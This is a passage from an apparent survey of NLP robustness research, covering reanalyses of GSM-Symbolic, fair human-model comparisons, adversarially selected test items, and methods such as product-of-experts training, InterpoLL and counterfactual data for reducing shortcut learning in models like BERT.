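Other evidence suggests that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added irrelevant documents and chat history to the prompts of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not make them write more, so the models seem to have treated similar material as useful information.

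### Altered problems that are also harder

In the main part of GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems, making 50 versions of each. Most models did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that some had seen the original problems in training and that their reasoning was fragile.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested which of these drops were larger than chance would explain. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They also found that the new problems could involve harder arithmetic. One original problem has a total of 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations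 in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the originals. This 4.5-point gap is not far from the model's actual drop of 5.9 points on the whole set.

This was one template, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new problems tend to be larger overall. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for differences in problem difficulty, and accuracy changed significantly for eight. Accounting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

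These reanalyses weaken the claim of a general decline but do not rule one out. With only 100 original problems, the standard error of an 80% score is 4 points, so a real drop of 5 points could easily go undetected. Ivanova and colleagues found some evidence of a decline when they tested seven unrelated models together (one-sided p = 0.023 for the largest model in each family and 0.039 for the smallest).

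The statistical objection also doesn't apply to GSM-NoOp, the test that adds irrelevant remarks to the problems. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it, and they called this the most interesting result in the paper. Any doubts about this part of the study have to be about the content of the problems.

### Comparing people and models fairly

Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows (competence) from what the speaker does on a particular occasion (performance). A tired reader can misread a sentence and still know its grammar. Similarly, the hurried crowd workers who did much worse than linguists on HANS surely understood English.

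A model can fail an adversarial test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Some models without instruction training, for example, probably misunderstood the task on HANS. It is easy to overlook this and treat a model's mistakes as a lack of ability, while treating people's mistakes as slips.

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) disputes an earlier claim that language models understand even very simple statements less well than people do. Its reanalysis concludes that the earlier work overestimated people's performance and underestimated the models'. People and the weaker models also had trouble with the same questions, in which a reader might reasonably infer something that the text doesn't state. Some of the "errors" may therefore have come from ordinary conversational habits that people and models share.

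Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers instead of judging the answers it writes. By this measure, Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, was about as accurate as the test allowed. The model evidently had information that its written answers didn't always reflect, so those answers understated its competence.

That is a good reason not to infer inability from written answers alone, but it doesn't make the comparison with people entirely fair. Nobody can read probabilities off a person, and people might also do better on a more sensitive measure. And the written answer is what matters to anyone who uses a model. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that some reasoning models come close to idealised judgements of grammar when told to answer as an expert in syntax, because ordinary people might also judge sentences differently if given that instruction.

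One way around this is to compare how much people and models lose when the same items change, instead of comparing their scores directly. Gardner and colleagues did this for four of their datasets:

| Dataset | People's score, original → edited | Model's score, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 → 93.9 | 93.8 → 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 → 90.3 | 90.3 → 85.7 |
| Quoref | 95.2 → 88.4 | 70.5 → 55.4 |
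| ROPES | 76.0 → 73.0 | 47.7 → 32.5 |

On IMDb, people scored almost as well on the edited reviews as on the originals, so the edits can't have made the reviews much harder or less clear. On Quoref, where readers have to work out whom or what a passage refers to, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so nearly half of the model's drop might reflect harder questions.

The people in this test were the researchers themselves, although none of them judged their own edits. Their scores probably reflect what people are capable of more than how a typical reader performs. That makes the scores the right standard for judging whether the edited examples have clear answers, but not for claiming that a model does worse than most people.

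A human score can also be too high because of how researchers choose the items. CORE-100 includes a scenario only if its raters clearly agreed on the best action in both versions, so the same raters are bound to score well on the final set. Their selectivity was 0.867 over everything they judged, including scenarios that the researchers later rewrote or dropped. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.876 on the final set therefore does not prove that it matches people. The CORE-100 paper acknowledges that its human figure is optimistic, and a new group of raters would give a better estimate.

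### Items chosen because a model failed

Researchers often make a test harder by testing candidate questions on a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 candidate questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. If the researchers keep only the questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 60%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. Selecting by B's errors would have reversed the result.

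The size of the distortion depends on how many errors the models share. If B made all the same mistakes as A, it would also score 0%, and the test would show a real weakness in both. If their errors were unrelated, B would score about 90%.

The results of an adversarial test can depend heavily on which model was used to build it. Jia and Liang's gibberish hurt the performance of the network it was selected against far more than that of another network. GPT-5.6 could still find clues to many of the answers in exam questions that Ovcharov had filtered with Claude Haiku 4.5.

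Selecting the questions that a model got wrong can exaggerate weaknesses even in that model. Suppose a model picks its words partly at random and has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It will get about 100 wrong on the first attempt, and those will look hard, but it will get about 90 of them right on a second attempt. Testing the model again on the selected questions shows how many of its failures were due to chance.

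Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing of contrast sets for this reason. They accept that a writer may try a few early edits on a model to learn which kinds are worth writing, but they don't think the writer should watch its answers while producing the actual test. They also recommend publishing contrast sets alongside a new dataset, because sets written later may reflect the weaknesses of existing models. Writing the test first also lets researchers decide in advance what result would satisfy them.

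Researchers who do want a model's help in finding difficult items can use several models and leave those models out of the final ranking. (They also collect adversarial examples in this way for training, where the aim is to improve a model instead of comparing it with others.)

Testing a model on items it wrote can also raise or lower its score. In the GSM-Symbolic rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on remarks it had written. Claude also drafted the scenarios for CORE-100, where Claude models came fourth and sixth. It is hard to know which way this affects the scores, because a model may do better by recognising its own style of distraction, or worse by writing remarks that it finds relevant.

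### Old failures and new models

A finding about one year's models may not hold for the next year's. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* began with its author's frustration that people in 2026 were still sharing the 2024 results as though they described current models. Those results were doubtful evidence even about the models of their own time, since GPT-4o handled the audited remarks. A claim about what language models can't do should therefore name the models and the date, and anyone applying it to newer models should rerun the test.

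Rerunning exactly the same items can mislead in the opposite direction, because newer models may have seen them in training. Someone who asks a new model the original car wash question may be testing its memory of an online joke. Paired versions help here too, because a model that has merely memorised "drive" will give the wrong answer when the person only wants to collect a gift card.

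## Can a heuristic be trained away, and does the repair hold on new data?

Once a challenge set has exposed a heuristic, researchers can train a model on similar examples until it passes. The model may pass by learning a new shortcut, so researchers need at least two scores to judge a repair: one on the test it was designed for and one on other data. They also need to check the score on the standard test set, since many repairs lower it. Most of the experiments used BERT or older networks, so the specific scores are mainly of historical interest.

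### Adding counterexamples

Jia and Liang tried to repair BiDAF by retraining it from scratch on SQuAD's training questions and copies of them with a distractor sentence at the end of the paragraph. They used the program's raw sentences because crowd workers would have cost too much at this scale. They then tested the network on AddSent and on a modified version that put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean when the correct answer was a person.

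| Test (F1) | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent with distractors first and new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Very little of the repair survived a change in the distractors (third row), although the first two rows suggest that it was almost complete, with almost no loss of performance. Jia and Liang concluded that the network had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed the distractors' position and the fake answers together, their experiment can't show which mattered more.

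In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on 700 examples from the version of the test with one random distractor. The share of exactly right answers rose from 63.6% to 74.6% when each paragraph's sentences were in their usual order, but only from 61.6% to 67.0% when they were shuffled so that the distractor could be anywhere. About half of the gain therefore seems to depend on the distractor's position. The other half may not reflect better reading either, because the shuffled paragraphs still contain the same stock fake answers.

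The training slightly lowered accuracy on other data, from 78.5% to 76.4% on SQuAD and from 42.4% to 40.5% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions from different sources. When Chen and Tanrikulu instead chose the 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during training, accuracy rose further on the distractors, to 76.9%, but fell further on TriviaQA, to 39.6%.

McCoy and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of the original training data. Afterwards, only DAM still had trouble with HANS. BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points on MNLI, but DAM fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN from 67.0% to 63.9%.

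But the added pairs came from the same 30 templates as the test, so the networks could have memorised the templates. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It did well on sentences that begin with an adverb, such as "Certainly the lawyers resigned" and "Probably the lawyers resigned", although the added pairs included neither kind. Training on the other templates had apparently stopped it from treating every clause of the premise as true, so it could use what it had already learned about the adverbs.

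The repair made BERT worse on some passives. HANS contains two kinds of passive. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers". Before the repair, BERT answered "entailment" for both. McCoy and colleagues included only the second kind in the added training data. After training on it, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right.

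BERT probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment" because every passive in the added data was a non-entailment. It replaced one shortcut with its opposite and lost an ability it had seemed to have. Gardner and colleagues' formula for edited examples predicts the same kind of reversal when all the edits change the label. Counterexamples added to training data therefore need to include both labels for each construction, which requires knowing in advance which constructions matter.

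McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives from another research group's dataset. In one pair, the premise is that a cat is not nastier than a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. HANS has no comparatives, uses different words, and has more plausible sentences. Training on the added pairs still improved BERT's accuracy dramatically on short comparatives and modestly on long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. The improvement transferred to new data, but that data, like HANS, pairs sentences made of the same words. The result suggests that BERT had learned to rely less on word overlap in general, but the test did not cover its other heuristics.

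### Changing the training objective

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes what the model gains from using a clue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start by training a simple "bias-only" model that has access to the suspected clue and little else. For HANS, this is a linear classifier that gets five measures of how similar the two sentences' words are, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They then train the main model on complete examples, but calculate the loss from a combination of the two models' probabilities:

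p_combined = softmax(log p_main + log p_bias)

A product of experts multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the bias-only model's, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Only the main model changes during this training, and the researchers use it alone at test time.

An example shows why this discourages the main model from learning the clue. Of the 2,419 MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, 89% are entailments, so a good bias-only model will give these pairs an entailment probability of about 0.89. Suppose the main model is still undecided and gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3. Multiplying the bias-only model's probabilities by these equal values and rescaling leaves them unchanged, so the combined probability of entailment is also about 0.89.

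For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the main model's raw score for entailment is the combined probability of entailment, minus 1 if entailment is the right label. Its size shows how hard an example pushes that score up or down:

| | Push up from each entailed pair | Push down from each other pair | Total up (2,158 pairs) | Total down (261 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1,439 | 87 |
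| Product of experts | 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 | 0.89 | 237 | 232 |

In ordinary training, the entailed pairs far outweigh the counterexamples, and the model learns to answer "entailment" whenever the words match. With the product of experts, each entailed pair has only a sixth as much effect on training, because the word overlap already predicts its label. Each counterexample has almost three times as much effect as before, so the two groups' total effects nearly cancel out. The main model can then reduce its loss on these pairs only by finding something that distinguishes the 261 counterexamples from the 2,158 entailed pairs, such as who did what to whom.

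The mathematical justification assumes that, among examples with the same label, the clue is unrelated to the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption in an artificial dataset by adding one marker that usually indicated the correct label and a second that showed when the first was unreliable. In the unreliable cases, the main model gave the label indicated by the first marker an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored that marker would have given it about 33%. The main model had learned to lower that label's probability to offset the bias-only model's mistakes.

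They therefore tried a variant, the learned mixin, that multiplies log p_bias by a number the main model chooses for each example. The main model can then switch the bias-only model off where it is unreliable. It can also switch it off everywhere, which brings back ordinary training, so a further variant penalises the combination when the bias-only model has too little influence. Clark and colleagues compared all of these with simple reweighting, in which each example counts for 1 minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the right label:

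| Training method | HANS | MNLI | AddSent | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 | 41.6 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 | 42.3 | 80.4 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The HANS and MNLI columns show BERT's accuracy, and the AddSent and SQuAD columns show F1 scores for an updated BiDAF. No method is best on both challenge sets. Reweighting gives the highest score on HANS but slightly lowers the score on AddSent. The ensemble methods that help most on AddSent also lower the SQuAD score the most.

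The largest gain, nine points on AddSent, is also the least convincing, because the method was fitted closely to that test. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty. Their bias-only model for SQuAD looks for the sentence that best matches the question's words, but it ignores pronouns and numbers because AddSent's distractors never share those with the question. Without this exclusion, the score was 48.3 instead of 51.8.

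### Repairs that don't need to name the clue

Researchers often don't know which clues a dataset contains. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced the bias-only model with TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, and trained it on the same complete examples as the main model. They expected such a small network to learn mostly the easy rules. It scored 67% on MNLI, and on HANS it labelled 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs.

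The researchers then sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43%, "entailment" for a pair with many shared words. Negation and word overlap are two of the best-known clues in MNLI, and TinyBERT had learned them without guidance.

| How BERT was trained | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
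|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product with Clark and colleagues' overlap model | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Product with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Product with TinyBERT, plus the ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The last column shows a large gain, but the column before it shows that BERT also began to reject many true entailments. If BERT had only become more likely to answer "non-entailment", regardless of the sentences, its gain on one kind of pair would have equalled its loss on the other. The gains are larger than the losses, so BERT did get somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart. Its overall accuracy on HANS rose from about 62% to 68% or 69% with all three methods.

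The small network also has to be weak enough. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model correctly labelled 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI examples. If the small network is too strong, it already labels most of the training examples correctly, so nearly all of the remaining training signal comes from the examples it gets wrong, and the main model learns to contradict its predictions.

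Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on other NLI datasets to see whether the repair carried over. With the product of experts, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a set of science questions, but fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on the GLUE diagnostic set. Average accuracy over six such datasets rose from 62.5% to 62.8%, or to 63.3% when they also kept the ordinary loss. Even these small gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose their settings using development data from each dataset. Two of the six, SPR and FN+, also contain strong clues of their own, so a higher score on them may not reflect better inference.

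Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, found a simpler way to use a weak model. They trained a network that ignores word order and recorded which training examples it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. In MNLI there were 63,390 of these, about a sixth of the data. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, and then again on only these examples. The second round raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second round on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%, so the gain came mainly from the choice of examples.

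The same method also improved results on question paraphrases. After training on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, BERT scored 34.5% on the high-overlap question pairs of PAWS. The second round of training raised this to 48.8% and lowered its QQP score by about two points. The gain on PAWS is large, but BERT still got fewer than half the pairs right on a test with two possible answers.

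A more recent method changes the model's internal representations. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, call it InterpoLL. A small network first divides the training examples into those it gets right, which mostly fit the shortcuts, and those it gets wrong, which mostly don't. Whenever the main model trains on an example of the first kind, the method mixes in an example of the second kind that has the same label:

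z = (1 − λ) × vector of the easy example + λ × vector of the hard example

Each vector is the encoder's representation of an example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For instance, an entailed pair with many shared words might get up to half of its representation from one with few. The label is still correct, but word overlap now predicts it less well.

| Training method | HANS | MNLI | Stress tests | GLUE-X |
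|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.9% | 62.9% | 69.3 |
| Sanh and colleagues' method | 71.8% | 83.8% | 62.3% | 69.5 |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 84.6% | 66.5% | 72.4 |

The last two columns matter most here. They show results on Naik and colleagues' stress tests for MNLI and on GLUE-X, which tests models for six tasks on data from other sources. Sanh and colleagues' method raised HANS scores by more than nine points but had almost no effect on either. Two other earlier methods that don't need to know the clues in advance also gained less than a point on GLUE-X. InterpoLL gained about three points on GLUE-X and lost hardly anything on MNLI, so it is the best evidence among these methods that a repair can hold on new data. It also helped larger models, raising T5-3B (3 billion parameters) from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS.

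When Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI reportedly fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. That is a surprisingly steep fall for so little noise, and it may point to a problem with the training set-up, which is a reason to wait for a replication.

Korakakis and colleagues also tested whether these methods remove a clue from the model. They measured how easily a simple classifier can read word overlap from the model's representations. Word overlap was easier to read after most of the earlier repairs than after ordinary training (3.9 with a product of experts, compared with 2.9). InterpoLL scored 2.7, too close to 2.9 to count as a clear reduction. A reduction may not be desirable if Bhaskar and colleagues are right that the better solution builds on word matching.

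### Editing examples to change the label

Researchers can try to collect data with fewer clues instead of working around those in an existing dataset. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers edit existing examples so that a different label applied. They started with about 1,670 SNLI pairs and collected two versions of each with a revised premise and two with a revised hypothesis, bringing the total to about 8,300 pairs.

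| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | With revised premises | With revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same amount of training data, including edited pairs lowered accuracy by 4 points on the original pairs and raised it by 20 on pairs with revised premises. Training on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs even beat training on 500,000 original pairs when tested on the revised premises. We would expect this if the edits made it harder to rely on the hypothesis alone, since the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 69% on SNLI's test set after ordinary training and 44% after training on the mixed data, though some of that fall probably comes from having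 far fewer examples.

On pairs with revised hypotheses, training on the 500,000 original pairs still gave the best result. All three columns use SNLI captions or edits by the same group of workers, so this table can't show whether the repair carries over to other data. For sentiment, however, Kaushik and co-workers reported better results on reviews from other sources. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that small edits produce simplistic changes, and they had a language model write looser versions with a different sentiment. Training on these versions improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and other kinds, and in some settings worked better than training on the hand-made edits.

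### Asking people to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, and the model answers as they write. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of linguists and computer scientists did this. One passage they used divides dust belts around stars into wide belts, with a radius of over 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts, with a radius of 20 to 30 and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 and relatively sharp boundaries. The model matched the phrase and answered "narrow". The team spent five to ten minutes on each passage and fooled the model with 62% of their questions, according to the count made before the organisers checked them.

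Such questions clearly help find weaknesses, but it is less clear that they make good training data. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had writers attack a model with NLI examples in three rounds, and trained a new model between rounds. Training on data from more rounds improved accuracy on adversarial examples, and mixing that data with ordinary data also improved accuracy on the original tests. These results don't show whether the same number of new ordinary examples would have helped as much.

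In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions for each. They earned the same basic pay, and workers trying to fool a model got 15 cents extra for each success.

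The researchers then built training sets of equal size. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, one set got those two, another got two random questions by the same group of writers, and a third got two ordinary questions. This separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for RoBERTa after training on each set of 11,330 questions:

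| Trained on | Questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary questions | Existing dataset (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| Random questions by people trying to fool BERT | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training on questions that had fooled a model improved performance on other questions of that kind. It also raised scores by 6 to 9 points on three adversarial test sets from an earlier study. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than models trained on ordinary ones. The pattern was similar when the researchers added the new questions to existing training data instead of using them alone.

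The middle row suggests that most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. The random questions produced nearly all of the benefit in the first column and almost none of the loss in the last. One possible reason is that a question with a wrong or unclear reference answer also counts as fooling the model, and the researchers had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. The adversarial questions also required numerical reasoning more often, so they were less like those in most other datasets.

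Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They collected 20 rounds of NLI hypotheses about ten paragraphs from old books in three ways: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, and with a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each method produced 550 hypotheses per round, and other workers checked every label. For the test, the researchers and five other NLI researchers wrote about 980 new hypotheses on the same paragraphs without looking at any model's answers.

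Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but adding more soon stopped helping much. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data (p < 0.01), although slightly fewer of its training examples remained after checking (6,911 compared with 7,684). The model trained on data from the unchanging adversary performed between the two, and was also significantly better than the one trained on ordinary data. The adversarial examples were more varied in words and grammar and contained fewer artefacts.

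The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and ordinary data was also better in the early rounds of the longer study. The amount of data per passage may matter more than the number of rounds. The training set in the table above has about three questions per passage, while the 20-round study has about 700 hypotheses per paragraph. After writing a few dozen hypotheses about one paragraph, people who are simply asked for more tend to repeat themselves, whereas people who have to fool a model need new ideas. This would also explain why even data collected against the unchanging adversary was eventually better than ordinary data.

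But the studies also measured different things. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on 12 datasets from other sources, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested theirs on the same ten paragraphs they had trained on. Wallace and colleagues used so few paragraphs to imitate, on a small scale, what years of collection would do for a whole task. Their result shows that persistent adversarial writing can cover a small subject more thoroughly, but not that the resulting model would do better on an eleventh paragraph. For a dataset of ordinary size and new texts, the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues is therefore still the better guide.

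## Does failure on one test predict failure on other data?

A model that fails HANS may also do badly on ordinary text or on another challenge set, but the HANS result alone doesn't show either. People often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- A heuristic fails on inputs that someone has built to defeat it.
- A model that uses the heuristic also does badly on ordinary text from new sources.
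- A low score on one challenge set predicts a low score on another.

HANS and earlier tests are strong evidence for the claim about purpose-built inputs. The evidence about ordinary text and other challenge sets is more mixed.

### Training on one NLI dataset and testing on another

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six networks on SNLI, MNLI or both, then tested them on a dataset they hadn't trained on. Accuracy fell every time, by 24.9 points on average. These are the results for three of the networks:

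| Trained on | Tested on | ESIM | KIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 59.2% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| MNLI | MNLI | 76.8% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 66.4% | 68.5% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | SICK | 47.9% | 50.9% | 55.0% |

The steep drops in performance on SICK, an older dataset of about 10,000 pairs, are hard to interpret because SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction. One of its pairs describes a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a gravel road. BERT answered "contradiction", which is right under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, but SICK's label is "neutral". A model that had learned SNLI's task perfectly would still get some SICK pairs wrong.

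Annotators for SNLI and MNLI followed nearly the same instructions, so the labels should mean the same thing in both datasets. Yet a BERT trained on MNLI scores 10 points lower on SNLI than a BERT trained on SNLI itself. In the other direction, the gap is 8.5 points. The MNLI-trained model scores only 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI, but this understates the loss because SNLI is the easier dataset. BERT therefore does clearly worse on a dataset it hasn't trained on, even a closely related one, though we can't tell from these scores how much of the loss comes from artefacts and how much from unfamiliar topics and vocabulary.

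KIM's results are a reason not to infer too much from a challenge set. Its word relations from WordNet gave it a lead of almost 18 points over ESIM on Glockner and colleagues' one-word edits. When both networks were tested on a new dataset here, KIM led by only 1.5 to 3 points.

In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained models on hypotheses alone and tested whether the clues from one dataset also predicted labels in others. They measured this with AUC, for which 0.5 is chance. Clues from MNLI scored 0.65 on SNLI and 0.61 on SICK, so they still helped. On JOCI, which pairs SNLI premises with automatically generated hypotheses, they scored 0.46, which means they were slightly misleading.

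The researchers then weighted MNLI's training examples so that the hypotheses alone were less predictive of the labels, and trained a full model on the result. With one setting, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI and fell from 68.5% to 61.4% on SNLI. The rise on JOCI is fairly direct evidence that relying on artefacts can lower accuracy on data that nobody designed to make the model fail. The fall on SNLI shows that the same reliance can also help on a new dataset.

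### Why better models are usually better elsewhere too

A model's score on its own test data often predicts how it will compare with other models on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, and compared their accuracy in and out of distribution. On several pairs of datasets, a straight line fitted to the two scores, after a standard rescaling, explained about 99% of the variation between models. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

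The same pattern appears in question answering. Besides its new Wikipedia questions, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* describes three sets of questions collected in the same way on other kinds of text:

| Source of the text | Average fall in models' F1 | Fall in people's F1 | Variation explained by SQuAD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 97% |
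| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 90% |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 89% |

Human scores fell only slightly on the new text, so the models' larger drops reflect trouble handling it. Still, models that scored higher on SQuAD usually scored higher on Amazon reviews too. A version of BiDAF fell from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on the reviews, and BERT-large fell from 92.7 to 80.8.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Each example is a point in a space with many dimensions, and two classes form round clouds of points. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and the centres also shift in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary:

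Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 88% and one with 85% falls to about 77%, so the first is still more accurate. The random shift has little effect because a random direction in a high-dimensional space almost never lines up with the direction a given classifier uses.

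The result no longer holds if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. Designers of challenge sets make a similar choice when they look for changes that a particular heuristic can't handle. We should therefore expect ordinary accuracy to predict performance on natural text better than it predicts performance on HANS.

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. When performance on the other datasets was plotted against performance on SQuAD, fully fine-tuned models mostly fell along one line, whatever their architecture. Two methods designed to make models more robust didn't raise performance on the other datasets above that line.

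Models that answered from a prompt, with or without solved examples, scored higher on other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best model fine-tuned on SQuAD beat the best one prompted with solved examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. SQuAD scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one.

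The trend also varied between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results, better SQuAD scores brought smaller gains than on other datasets. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly only once they had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features, models that do better in distribution can do worse out of distribution.

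### Do challenge sets agree with one another?

A model can do very well on one challenge set and badly on another. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT ten times and averaged its scores. It got 95.3% on Glockner and colleagues' one-word edits, 62.9% on Naik and colleagues' antonym test, 61.6% on HANS and 41.1% on the numerical reasoning test. The first two tests replace a word to create mostly contradictions, yet their scores differ by over 30 points. Part of that gap may come from the antonym test's doubtful labels and more complicated sentences.

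Another question is whether a training run that does well on one challenge set also does well on others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 100 BERT-large models, made by pre-training the network five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times on MNLI. Scores on the stress tests differed systematically between the five pre-trained networks. The earlier study of 100 runs did not vary the pre-training.

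The paper uses rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated:

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 0.07 |
| MNLI and spelling errors | 0.40 |
| HANS and antonyms | about 0 |
| HANS and "and true is true" | 0.2 |
| "and true is true" and "and false is not true" | 0.4 to 0.5 |

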